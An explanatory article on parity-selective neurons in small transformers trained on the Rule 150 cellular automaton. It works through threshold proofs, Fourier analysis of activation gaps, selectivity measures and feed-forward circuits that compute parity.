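# Parity-selective neurons in transformer feed-forward layers: how they are found and what they prove

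## Parity, feed-forward neurons and the first reported example

A parity-selective neuron is a unit in a neural network whose average activation differs between inputs with an odd number of ones and inputs with an even number. The clearest example comes from Gray (2026), who trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict a row of ones and zeros that changes by an odd-or-even rule. Gray then searched the trained models for units that respond differently to odd and even counts of ones.

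The study of parity-selective neurons is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does by examining its internal components. Researchers in this field often find a unit whose activity follows some property of the input, and then have to decide how much they can conclude from it about the network's computation. Parity is a good practice case because its full truth table for three bits has only eight lines, but a simple weighted vote of the bits cannot produce it.

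### Parity on three bits

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. For two bits this is the "exclusive or" of logic, XOR for short, which is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1. Applying XOR along a longer string, one bit after another, gives the same answer as counting the ones, so the two names mean the same thing here. With three bits there are eight possible patterns:

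| Left | Centre | Right | Number of ones | Parity (XOR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The four patterns with XOR=1 (001, 010, 100 and 111) are the odd patterns, and the other four are the even patterns.

Flipping any one bit changes the number of ones by exactly one, so it always changes the parity. Guessing parity from similar inputs therefore works badly. Suppose every row of the table is known except 111, whose parity is 1. The three patterns that differ from it in one bit (011, 101 and 110) all have parity 0. The three that differ in two bits have parity 1, and 000, which differs in all three, has parity 0. Copying the nearest neighbours gives the wrong answer, and so does taking the majority of all seven known rows,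 by four to three. The same count holds whichever row is missing.

Parity also defeats the simplest kind of artificial neuron, one that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold. The best-known source for this is Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, a book on what such machines can and cannot recognise. The proof for two bits is short. Call the bits x₁ and x₂, the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ, and let the neuron answer 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ. To compute XOR it has to meet four conditions:

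- on 00 the answer is 0, so 0 ≤ θ
- on 10 the answer is 1, so w₁ > θ
- on 01 the answer is 1, so w₂ > θ
- on 11 the answer is 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the conditions for 10 and 01 gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ ≥ θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the condition for 11, so no choice of weights and threshold works. The same is true for three bits, because the four rows whose third bit is 0 form the two-bit XOR table.

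Minsky and Papert had already published a second proof, which extends to any number of bits, in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967). Parity does not depend on the order of the bits. If some set of weights computed it, then shuffling those weights among the bits would also work, and so would the average over all shuffles, which gives every bit the same weight. The weighted sum would then be a linear function of the number of ones. For three bits, it would have to be at or below the threshold for zero ones, above it for one, at or below it for two and above it for three, which is impossible because a linear function crosses a threshold at most once.

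The 1967 paper also covers machines with an intermediate layer, where the final weighted sum runs over the outputs of other yes-or-no units instead of the raw bits. Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine can compute parity only if at least one intermediate unit depends on every input bit. In an online comment written long afterwards, Minsky complained that people who had not read the book thought it showed only that parity is not linearly separable (that no single weighted sum and threshold can compute it). He stated the book's result more strongly, saying that parity needs many neurons with inputs from every point. For three bits, the theorem requires at least one unit that depends on left, centre and right together, but that unit need not compute parity itself. For example, a unit that outputs 1 only for the pattern 111 also depends on all three bits.

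### Inside a transformer block

A transformer treats its input as a sequence of positions. In a language model each position is a word or part of a word, and in Gray's models it is one cell of the row. For every position the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. According to *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), this list starts as an encoding of the item at that position plus an encoding of the position itself.

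The model then passes these lists through a series of blocks, also called layers. Each block has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each part adds its result to the stream. So at any depth, the stream is the initial encoding plus everything these parts have added so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents this sum as an approximation, because normalisation steps also rescale the numbers along the way.

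Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes how much weight to give the others and adds a weighted blend of their contents to the residual stream there. The feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes attention as carrying information across residual streams and the feed-forward layer as computing within one. In the three-bit task, the stream at a given cell starts with that cell's own bit and no information about its neighbours, so attention has to bring in the left and right bits before any feed-forward neuron at that cell can depend on all three.

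*Tracr* (2023), a tool for building transformers whose inner workings are known in advance, writes the feed-forward layer as

MLP(x) = σ(xW₁)W₂

Here x is the list of numbers at one position. The matrix W₁ turns it into a set of weighted sums, the function σ acts on each sum separately, and W₂ combines the results into a list that goes back into the stream. In practice, each sum usually also includes a constant, the bias. A neuron here is one hidden unit of the layer, meaning one weighted sum together with the function applied to it. Its pre-activation is the sum before σ acts, and its activation is the value afterwards.

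The function σ in Gray's models is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As a simplified example, suppose a neuron takes the three bits directly as inputs, with a weight of 1 on each and a bias of −2. Its pre-activation is −2 on 000, −1 on patterns with a single one, 0 on those with two, and 1 on 111. The ReLU makes the activation 1 on 111 and 0 on the other seven patterns.

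A ReLU neuron is active exactly when its weighted sum exceeds a threshold, so the proof about thresholds applies to it. No neuron whose only inputs are the three bits can be active on all four odd patterns and inactive on all four even ones. A layer of several neurons can compute parity because W₂ can add up their outputs. A single neuron in a later layer may also be able to, because its inputs include the results of earlier nonlinear steps.

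### The Rule 150 experiment

Gray's task was to predict a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update at once by a fixed local rule. In Rule 150, each cell's next value is the XOR of its left neighbour, itself and its right neighbour. The rule's number encodes its truth table. The outputs for inputs 111 down to 000 form the string 10010110, which is 150 in binary. Each row had 101 cells. The transformer had two blocks, each with four attention heads and a feed-forward layer of 128 ReLU neurons. Its residual stream had 64 numbers at each position.

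Gray tested whether such a model could work out a part of the rule that its training never showed it directly. In each run, he held out one of the eight patterns. Wherever it occurred, at any timestep, training withheld the correct next value of the centre cell and did not score the model's prediction. A model that relied on resemblance to the other seven patterns would get the held-out one wrong, for the reason given above. Gray proved this for several families of similarity-based methods. He also ran nearest-neighbour methods, Gaussian processes, support vector machines and random forests on the task, and all scored 0% on the held-out pattern.

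The hidden value does leave a trace at later timesteps. Take 111 as the hidden pattern and a row that is all zeros except for three adjacent ones. Seven cells around them develop as follows:

| Time | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 1 0 ? 0 1 0 |
| 2, if the hidden value is 1 | 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 |
| 2, if the hidden value is 0 | 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 |

The question mark is the cell whose neighbourhood was 111. Training never scores that cell, but it does score the row at time 2, where the true values are 1 1 0 1 0 1 1. A model that puts 0 there and then applies the visible part of the rule correctly gets three cells wrong at time 2, the one in the same position as the question mark and its two neighbours. Flipping one input always flips an XOR, so a wrong value in a neighbourhood whose other two cells are right always produces a wrong output.

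To learn from those errors, training has to connect them to the unscored prediction one step earlier. Gray did this by feeding the model's unrounded predictions for time 1 back in as the input for time 2, so that the correction for an error at time 2 could flow back through them. The paper calls this soft unrolling. Accuracy on hidden patterns was 96.7% with soft unrolling, 65.5% with hard unrolling, which cuts off that flow, and 63.1% with no unrolling. The paper also reports 96.7% as its average for a larger rule with five-cell neighbourhoods, so the comparison probably concerns that rule and not Rule 150.

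A separate calculation checked that the later rows contain enough information to determine the hidden values. A row of 101 cells has on average 12.5 cells with the hidden pattern, each with an unknown value. One timestep gives no equations for these values. Two timesteps give 31.4 equations on average, which determined every unknown in every sample that Gray tried. The equations assume XOR, so the calculation shows that someone who already knows the rule could recover the hidden values, whereas the model has to learn the rule at the same time.

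Gray counted a run as a success if the model got at least 70% of the hidden-pattern cells right. Rule 150 had 80 runs, with ten random starts for each of the eight patterns. After 50 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), 8 of them had succeeded, compared with 41 of 80 for Rule 30 and 55 of 80 for Rule 106, two other three-cell rules. The eight Rule 150 successes were split evenly between patterns 2 and 5 in the paper's list. Gray then ran the other six patterns for 220 epochs, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded.

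The two success rates therefore cover different sets of patterns. On the six that Gray re-ran, successes rose from 0 to 47 out of 60, but nobody has reported results for patterns 2 and 5 with the longer training. Four of the six patterns succeeded in all ten runs, which is hard to attribute to luck. Patterns 0 and 7, which are 000 and 111 if the paper numbers them in binary order, succeeded in three and four runs respectively. Since a hidden entry can only be 0 or 1, seven out of twenty is no better than chance. Gray notes that on two of the patterns some runs settle on a consistent alternative rule.

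Accuracy on the hidden pattern stayed low until accuracy on the visible ones reached roughly 85%, and then rose sharply. Gray's explanation, which fits the worked example, is that while the model makes many mistakes on the visible patterns, an error at time 2 gives little information about which value at time 1 was wrong.

### The parity neurons that Gray reports

Gray examined two independently trained models, from random seeds 4444 and 456, that had reached 100% on the hidden pattern. Most of this analysis concerns whole layers or the model's final output. Gray separately proves, with a hand-built circuit, that a single transformer block can compute the rule, but reports very little about individual neurons. In the feed-forward layer of the second block (layer 1 in the paper, which counts from zero), the top neurons' mean activations differ by up to 1.0 between XOR=1 and XOR=0 inputs. Gray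 identifies only one neuron, neuron 20 of the seed 456 model, whose mean activation is 1.00 when XOR is 1 and 0.00 when XOR is 0.

Gray calls these units parity neurons. "Parity-selective" is a more cautious name because it implies only a large difference between the averages (the activation gap), not anything about what the neuron does in the model.

The revised version of the paper appears to contain no table of neuron 20's activation on each of the eight patterns and no count of how many of the layer's 128 neurons have a large gap. In the ablations reported for these models, Gray disabled entire layers to see what the model lost, so the results do not show what would happen to the predictions if only neuron 20 were disabled.

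The means of 1.00 on odd patterns and 0.00 on even patterns are consistent with neuron 20 having an activation of 1 on every odd pattern and 0 on every even one. The threshold argument would rule this out for a neuron whose only inputs were the three bits. But neuron 20 is in the second block, where the residual stream also contains the first feed-forward layer's output, so the argument does not show whether neuron 20 has these activations.

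## What the activation gap measures

Neuron 20's means of 1.00 and 0.00 each average over four patterns, and many different sets of activations have the same averages. The activation gap is the difference between the two means. Write a(x) for a neuron's activation on pattern x. If all eight patterns are equally common, then

gap = ¼[a(001) + a(010) + a(100) + a(111)] − ¼[a(000) + a(011) + a(101) + a(110)]

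In a trained transformer, the activation may also vary with the rest of the row and with the cell's position. In that case, a(x) is the neuron's average activation over all places where pattern x occurs.

A neuron that is 1 on every odd pattern and 0 on every even one has a gap of 1. A neuron that is 1 on 111 and 0 elsewhere has a gap of ¼. A neuron that copies the left bit has a gap of 0, because the left bit is 1 on two odd patterns (100 and 111) and on two even ones (101 and 110).

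The size of the gap also depends on the neuron's scale, which is arbitrary. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the model's predictions unchanged but makes the gap ten times as large. A gap of 1.0 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large the neuron's activations usually are.

### The gap as a Fourier coefficient

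Fourier analysis is best known for splitting a sound into pure tones. A version for functions of bits splits a function into parts, each of which depends only on the parity of one particular set of bits. Three bits, labelled L, C and R for left, centre and right, form eight sets, counting the empty set ∅. For each set S, let χ_S(x) be +1 if pattern x has an even number of ones among the bits in S, and −1 if it has an odd number:

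| Pattern | ∅ | L | C | R | LC | LR | CR | LCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| 001 | + | + | + | − | + | − | − | − |
| 010 | + | + | − | + | − | + | − | − |
| 011 | + | + | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| 100 | + | − | + | + | − | − | + | − |
| 101 | + | − | + | − | − | + | − | + |
| 110 | + | − | − | + | + | − | − | + |
| 111 | + | − | − | − | + | + | + | − |

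The last column is the parity of all three bits, with + on the even patterns and − on the odd ones.

A neuron's activation on the eight patterns is a list of eight numbers, and any such list is a weighted sum of these columns. The weights are the Fourier coefficients. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025), which applies the same analysis to explanations of model predictions, gives the formula for them. For three bits it is

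â(S) = ⅛ Σ a(x) χ_S(x)

where the sum runs over the eight patterns. Adding up â(S) χ_S(x) over the eight sets gives back a(x).

The formula picks out the coefficient for one set because the row-by-row products of any two different columns add up to zero. A bit in both sets contributes the same sign twice and cancels, so the product is the column for the bits in only one of the two sets, which has four plus signs and four minus signs. The other seven columns therefore contribute nothing to the coefficient. The workshop notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) prove that every real-valued function of any number of bits has exactly one expansion of this kind.

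For the set LCR, the formula adds the activations on even patterns and subtracts those on odd ones:

â(LCR) = ⅛[4 × (mean on even patterns) − 4 × (mean on odd patterns)] = −½ × gap

So the gap equals −2 times the parity coefficient. The minus sign appears only because the LCR column is negative on odd patterns.

The other seven coefficients have no effect on the gap, so only a neuron that depends on all three bits can have a nonzero gap. If a neuron ignores the right bit, its activation is the same on any two patterns that differ only in that bit. One of the two patterns is odd and the other is even, so their activations cancel. For example, a neuron that fires when L and C are both 1 fires on 110 and 111, and its gap is zero. Minsky and Papert's theorem requires at least one intermediate unit that depends on every bit, and any unit with a nonzero gap is such a unit. However, a neuron can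 depend on all three bits and still have a gap of zero. For example, a neuron whose activation equals the number of ones has a mean of 1.5 on both odd and even patterns.

### The gap before the ReLU

A neuron's pre-activation has a gap too. Suppose it is a linear function of the three bits:

z = w_L·L + w_C·C + w_R·R + b

Each bit is 1 in two of the four odd patterns and two of the four even ones. The mean of z is therefore ½(w_L + w_C + w_R) + b for both groups, so the gap is zero whatever the weights.

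The result holds for two or more bits. For any chosen bit, flipping one other bit pairs each pattern with a pattern that has the same value for the chosen bit but opposite parity. The chosen bit is therefore 1 equally often among odd and even patterns. The argument fails for a single bit because there is no other bit to flip, and the bit is itself the parity.

Fourier coefficients also show that a linear pre-activation has a gap of zero. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) defines a function's degree as the size of the largest set whose Fourier coefficient is nonzero. On three bits, a nonzero gap requires degree 3, and a linear function has degree at most 1. Adding products of two bits, such as L·C, would raise the degree only to 2, so the gap would still be zero.

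The neuron from the previous section that detects 111 has pre-activations of −1, −1, −1 and 1 on the odd patterns, and −2, 0, 0 and 0 on the even patterns. Both sets average −½. After the ReLU, the means are ¼ for the odd patterns and 0 for the even ones. The ReLU alone produces this neuron's gap, by setting to zero the negative values that had balanced the positive one.

In a later layer, the pre-activation is a weighted sum of numbers that earlier steps have already changed, plus a bias. The gap of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gaps, and the bias has no gap. So the pre-activation gap can be nonzero only if at least one of those numbers already has a nonzero gap, which means that some parity information came from earlier in the network.

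That information may be quite limited. A neuron that fires only on 111 has a gap of ¼, and a later neuron that takes its output as an input can have a gap as a result, although neither computes parity. Even in the first block, a small pre-activation gap could appear before any feed-forward neuron has acted, because attention and normalisation deliver the neighbouring bits to the feed-forward layer and neither step is exactly linear.

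Comparing the gap before and after the ReLU would show whether a neuron creates its gap or whether at least part of it was already there. Gray's figures for neuron 20 are mean activations, so they don't show which is the case.

### One neuron, one odd pattern

A neuron whose pre-activation is linear in the bits can still have a gap after the ReLU, but if its activation is zero on every even pattern, it can fire on at most one odd pattern.

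To prove this, suppose such a neuron fires on two different odd patterns, p and q. If we swap the values of one bit where they differ, each pattern changes in exactly one bit, so both become even. For example, swapping the left bits of p = 100 and q = 010 gives 000 and 110.

The swap only moves a bit's value from one pattern to the other, so the sum of the two pre-activations stays the same. In the example, z(100) + z(010) and z(000) + z(110) both equal w_L + w_C + 2b. The neuron fires on p and q, so their pre-activations are both positive, and so is the sum. At least one of the two even patterns must therefore have a positive pre-activation, and the neuron fires on it. This contradicts the assumption that it fires on no even pattern.

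The proof does not depend on having three bits, but the gap of a neuron that fires on a single odd pattern shrinks as the number of bits grows. With three bits there are four odd patterns, so the gap is one quarter of the neuron's activation on the pattern it fires on. With five bits there are sixteen odd patterns, so the gap is one sixteenth of that activation.

### Two readings of neuron 20

A ReLU never gives a negative output, so positive and negative activations cannot cancel in neuron 20's mean of 0.00 on even patterns. If the mean is exactly zero, the activation is zero on all four. The mean of 1.00 on odd patterns is less informative, because it fixes only the total of the four activations, which is 4. Both of these profiles fit:

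- 1, 1, 1, 1 on the four odd patterns, which makes neuron 20 a full parity neuron, one that separates every odd pattern from every even one
- 4, 0, 0, 0 on the four odd patterns, which makes it a pattern detector, a neuron that fires on exactly one pattern

Multiplying the weights and bias of the earlier 111 detector by four is enough to build a pattern detector from the raw bits. A full parity neuron requires earlier nonlinear steps, as the threshold argument showed. Neurons with intermediate profiles such as 2, 2, 0, 0 also fit the published means, but they require those steps too, because they fire on more than one odd pattern and on no even patterns.

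The full parity neuron has only two nonzero Fourier coefficients, ½ for the empty set and −½ for LCR. If the pattern detector's pattern is 111, all eight of its coefficients are ½ or −½. Both neurons have the same parity coefficient, −½, so their gaps are equal. The gap leaves out the six coefficients for single bits and pairs of bits, which are all zero for the full parity neuron but not for the pattern detector.

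Because the published means are rounded, a mean of 0.00 could be anything below 0.005, so the activations on the four even patterns could add up to almost 0.02. A full parity neuron could therefore have a little activity on even patterns, and its four odd activations need not be equal. A neuron that is linear in the bits must still get all its odd activation from a single pattern. If it fired on two odd patterns, the swap argument would limit their combined activation to less than 0.02, but the four odd activations have to add up to about 4.

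Gray also trained linear probes, which are linear classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal numbers. The probes predicted XOR with 51.6% accuracy from the initial encoding, 56.8% after the first block and 98.4% after the second. A full parity neuron is itself a perfect linear classifier for parity, since its pre-activation is positive on odd patterns and not on even ones. If neuron 20 could classify parity this way from the first block's output, a probe on that output should have scored far higher than 56.8%.

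The probe result does not rule out a full parity neuron, because the second block's attention acts between Gray's probe and the feed-forward layer containing neuron 20, and could supply the missing information. The low score is also not evidence against a pattern detector. Even when all three bits are perfectly readable, none of them is correlated with parity, so a linear probe for XOR has almost nothing to learn from.

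Gray's hand-built circuit for Rule 150 also shows that a model does not need a full parity neuron. It can use four feed-forward neurons, one for each odd pattern, each with a profile like 4, 0, 0, 0. The trained models may work differently, but neuron 20 seems at least as likely to be a pattern detector as a full parity neuron. Its average activation on each of the eight patterns would probably show which it is.

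### Measures that separate the two readings

Researchers who study image networks have long had a similar problem with units that seem to respond to one class of object. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted a selectivity index from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class with the highest mean, and μ_−max is its mean on all other classes. Dividing by the sum removes the dependence on scale. The index runs from 0, for a unit with the same mean on every class, to 1, for a unit that is active on only one class. This range requires non-negative activations, such as those after a ReLU. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) also calculates its version from activations after the nonlinear step. Pre-activations can be negative, so the denominator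 can be zero and the index loses its meaning.

With odd and even patterns as the two classes, the index for neuron 20 is (1 − 0)/(1 + 0) = 1. The calculation uses only the two means, so the result is the same whether the neuron's activations on the odd patterns are 1, 1, 1, 1 or 4, 0, 0, 0.

Measures that use the individual activations do separate the profiles. One is the accuracy of the best threshold, where inputs above the threshold count as odd and the rest as even. For 4, 0, 0, 0, the best threshold lies between 0 and 4 and classifies one odd pattern and all four even patterns correctly, or 5 out of 8 (62.5%). Another is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen odd pattern has a higher activation than a randomly chosen even one, with ties counting as half. For 4, 0, 0, 0, this is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ½ = 0.625. A third is the correlation between activation and parity.

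| Odd patterns | Even patterns | Gap | Selectivity index | Best-threshold accuracy | AUROC | Correlation with parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 62.5% | 0.625 | 0.38 |
| 10.1 each | 10 each | 0.1 | 0.005 | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The last row shows the opposite error. That neuron separates odd from even perfectly, but its high baseline makes both the gap and the index look negligible.

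In Fourier terms, the squared correlation is the share of the neuron's variance that comes from the parity coefficient. That share is 100% for the full parity neuron and one seventh for the pattern detector, because the detector's seven non-constant coefficients are equally large.

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) found that two common measures of selectivity gave very different results for units in AlexNet, an early image classifier. They used more than 700,000 photographs that the network had classified correctly. In one layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units they examined scored above 0.9 on the selectivity index. Only 14 scored above 0.9 on the other measure, which takes the 60 images that activate a unit most and calculates the share that belong to a single class.

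One unit did well on both measures for monarch butterflies but was a poor detector of them. Its selectivity index was 0.92, and 59 of its top 60 images showed monarchs. But the photographs included 1,241 monarchs, so a threshold at the top 60 missed about 95% of them, and 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all. At the lower threshold that best balanced missed monarchs against false alarms, more than 99% of the images above it showed something else. Gale and colleagues concluded that the unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes.

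They also constructed an example that matches the problem with neuron 20 almost exactly. A unit that is active on only one image out of a large class gets a selectivity index of 1, and so does a unit that is strongly active on every image in the class and on nothing else. Gale and colleagues cite earlier work that found units of the second kind in small recurrent networks for short-term memory, where some units were more active for every word containing a certain letter than for any other word. They found no such units in the AlexNet layers they studied.

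Monarchs made up fewer than one in 500 of the photographs, so even a low false-alarm rate produced far more false alarms than correct detections. False alarms are less of a problem for parity, because odd patterns make up half of the truth table. Missed cases are still a problem, because a pattern detector misses three of the four odd patterns.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures of how well a description fits a neuron, including mean activation difference, which uses the same formula as the activation gap. In one test, they randomly removed half of the labels for the correct concept, which makes the description too narrow and should lower the score. Mean activation difference fell noticeably for only about 60% of neurons, well below the 90% they required. AUROC failed another test, in which they added false labels to make the description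 too broad. Five measures, including correlation, passed both tests.

Most of these failures came from rare concepts. If a neuron is 1 on ten of 10,000 inputs and 0 on the rest, removing five of the ten correct labels only changes the difference in means from 1 to 0.9995. For a full parity neuron on three bits, removing two of the four odd labels reduces the difference from 1 to 0.67. The results of Oikarinen and colleagues are therefore no reason to avoid AUROC for parity on balanced inputs, or to think the gap is useless there.

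The gap can help separate the two readings if a researcher also computes it for rival descriptions. For a neuron that is 4 on 111 and 0 elsewhere, the difference in means is 1 for the label "odd" and 4 for the label "is 111". For a full parity neuron, it is 1 for "odd" and 0.57 for "is 111".

### False gaps from unbalanced inputs

Everything so far assumes that the eight patterns are equally common. If they are not, a neuron with no parity information can have a gap. Suppose each bit is independently 1 with probability 25%, and a neuron simply copies the left bit. The probabilities of the patterns are:

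- 27/64 for 000
- 9/64 for each pattern with a single one
- 3/64 for each pattern with two ones
- 1/64 for 111

The odd patterns have a total probability of 28/64. The left bit is 1 in two of them, 100 and 111, which have a combined probability of 10/64, so the neuron's mean activation on odd inputs is 10/28, or about 0.36. The even patterns have a total probability of 36/64. The left bit is 1 in 101 and 110, which have a combined probability of 6/64, so the mean on even inputs is 6/36, or about 0.17. The neuron therefore has a gap of about 0.19, although it depends on only one bit. A neuron that adds all three bits has a gap three times as large, about 0.57.

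Odd inputs contain more ones on average than even inputs. Ones are rare, so an even input is usually 000, whereas an odd input must contain at least one 1.

The sign columns of the Fourier expansion are no longer all orthogonal over these inputs. The product of the L and LCR columns is the CR column, which averages ¼ here but zero over balanced inputs. Changing the input distribution changes the Fourier coefficients of the same function (*A Fourier View of REINFORCE*, 2018). *Boolean Functions with Biased Inputs* (2019) uses an expansion with columns adjusted to the bias, which reduce to the ordinary parity columns when ones and zeros are equally likely.

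When the number of bits is small, a simpler remedy is to average the neuron's activation separately for each of the eight patterns and then give the eight averages equal weight. The neuron that copies the left bit then has a gap of zero again.

The Rule 150 model's data do not have this problem in the first row, because Gray drew each cell as an independent fair bit. Later rows could be less balanced if the automaton turned different rows into the same one, but Rule 150 does this only when the number of cells is a multiple of three. In that case, a repeating row of 110110… becomes all zeros, as does a row of all zeros. With 101 cells, different rows always lead to different rows, so all rows remain equally likely at every timestep. Neuron 20's two means should therefore be free of this kind of false gap, provided that Gray averaged over all cells, not a selected subset.

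## How feed-forward layers compute parity, and the gaps each method leaves

A feed-forward layer can compute parity in several ways, and each produces a different set of activation gaps. The circuits in this section give the right answer on every pattern, but most of their neurons have gaps well below 1, and some essential neurons have a gap of zero.

### How the neurons' gaps add up

Suppose the output y is a constant plus a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, y = c + v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … As with a pre-activation, the gap of the sum is the weighted sum of the gaps:

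gap(y) = v₁·gap(a₁) + v₂·gap(a₂) + …

Each term is one neuron's contribution to the output gap. If the output is 1 on odd patterns and 0 on even ones, the contributions must add up to 1, though individual contributions can be zero or negative.

In a transformer, y can be the logit, the raw score whose sign decides the prediction. The sum then also includes everything that attention and earlier blocks added to the residual stream, and those terms can have gaps too.

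The size of the whole logit gap follows from another of Gray's measurements. As a polynomial in the bits, three-bit parity is

L + C + R − 2·LC − 2·LR − 2·CR + 4·LCR

The product LCR is 1 only on 111, so its gap is ¼. Every other term depends on at most two bits and has a gap of zero. The gap of any polynomial in the three bits is therefore a quarter of its LCR coefficient. Gray fitted such polynomials to the outputs of the two Rule 150 models and found interaction coefficients between −25.3 and 46.1. The 46.1 is presumably an LCR coefficient, since LCR is the only interaction with a positive coefficient in the parity formula. That model's logit gap would then be about 11.5.

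Normalisation layers complicate the addition because they rescale the numbers by a factor that depends on the numbers themselves. In Gray's hand-built circuit this factor is always positive, so it preserves the sign of the logit, but it can differ between inputs. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on one odd pattern and one even pattern, and 0 on all others. Its gap is zero, but if normalisation doubles the numbers on the odd pattern only, the neuron contributes to the logit gap. The contributions add up exactly again if a researcher applies each input's factor before averaging.

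### Two bits with two neurons

The smallest example is XOR on two bits, x₁ and x₂. Take the neurons h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the output h₁ − 2h₂:

| x₁ x₂ | Parity | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gap | | 0 | −½ | 1 |

The entire output gap comes from h₂, which has a gap of −½ and an output weight of −2. But h₂ is active only on 11, so it doesn't distinguish 00 from 01. The circuit needs h₁ for that, even though h₁ contributes nothing to the output gap.

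Because x₁ + x₂ is never negative, the ReLU changes nothing and h₁ equals the number of ones, so its gap is zero. Direct connections from the inputs to the output could replace h₁. *Learning Internal Representations* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes a network that learned XOR this way, with direct connections and one hidden unit. After 558 passes through the four input patterns, the hidden unit came on only for 00 and turned the output off, while the direct connections turned the output off for 11. The hidden unit's gap is about −½, and the direct connections have no gap. In a transformer, the residual stream can serve as the direct connections because it carries the bits past the feed-forward layer.

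### One neuron for each odd pattern

Gray's four-neuron circuit for Rule 150 has one pattern detector for each odd pattern. With bits of 0 and 1, these weights work:

- d₁₀₀ = ReLU(L − C − R)
- d₀₁₀ = ReLU(C − L − R)
- d₀₀₁ = ReLU(R − L − C)
- d₁₁₁ = ReLU(L + C + R − 2)

| Pattern | d₁₀₀ | d₀₁₀ | d₀₀₁ | d₁₁₁ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
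| 010 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gap | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | 1 |

Each detector contributes a quarter of the output gap. The circuit also needs a negative constant to turn the sum of the detectors' outputs into a logit, so that even patterns give a negative score instead of zero.

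Gray proves a more general result with eight detectors, one for every pattern. A detector's output weight is +1 if the rule's answer for its pattern is 1, and −1 if the answer is 0. For parity, the detectors for even patterns have gaps of −¼ and weights of −1, so each of the eight detectors contributes ¼ to the output gap. That gap is 2 because the output now runs from −1 to 1.

The eight detectors can compute any of the 256 three-bit rules, because only the output weights change from rule to rule. Their gaps stay at ¼ or −¼ whichever rule the layer computes. So a neuron can have the gap expected of a parity detector in a layer that doesn't compute parity.

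The detectors also work with imprecise inputs. In the proof, attention delivers each bit as a positive or negative number of varying size, and the detectors work as long as the largest size is less than twice the smallest. The main drawback is that the number of neurons doubles with every extra bit. Ten bits need 512 detectors, each with a gap of 1/512 of its peak activation.

### Neurons that count

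Since parity depends only on the number of ones, a circuit can also count them. A counting neuron comes on when at least a given number of bits are 1. For three bits, let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be 1 when there are at least one, two and three ones, and let the output be c₁ − c₂ + c₃:

| Number of ones | Patterns | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | c₁ − c₂ + c₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 001, 010, 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
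| 2 | 011, 101, 110 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gap | | ¼ | −½ | ¼ | 1 |

The neuron with the largest gap, c₂, is more active on even patterns than on odd ones. It still moves the output in the correct direction because its output weight is −1.

For n bits, the circuit has n neurons, and the gap of the neuron cᵢ is

gap(cᵢ) = ± C(n−1, i−1) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

with a plus sign if i is odd and a minus sign if it is even. C(n−1, i−1) is the number of ways to choose i−1 items from n−1. To see why, pair the patterns that differ only in their last bit. Each pair has one odd and one even pattern, and cᵢ has the same activation on both unless the other n−1 bits contain exactly i−1 ones. In that case the last bit decides whether the count reaches i. There are C(n−1, i−1) such pairs out of 2ⁿ⁻¹. In all of them, cᵢ is on for the pattern with i ones, which is odd when i is odd.

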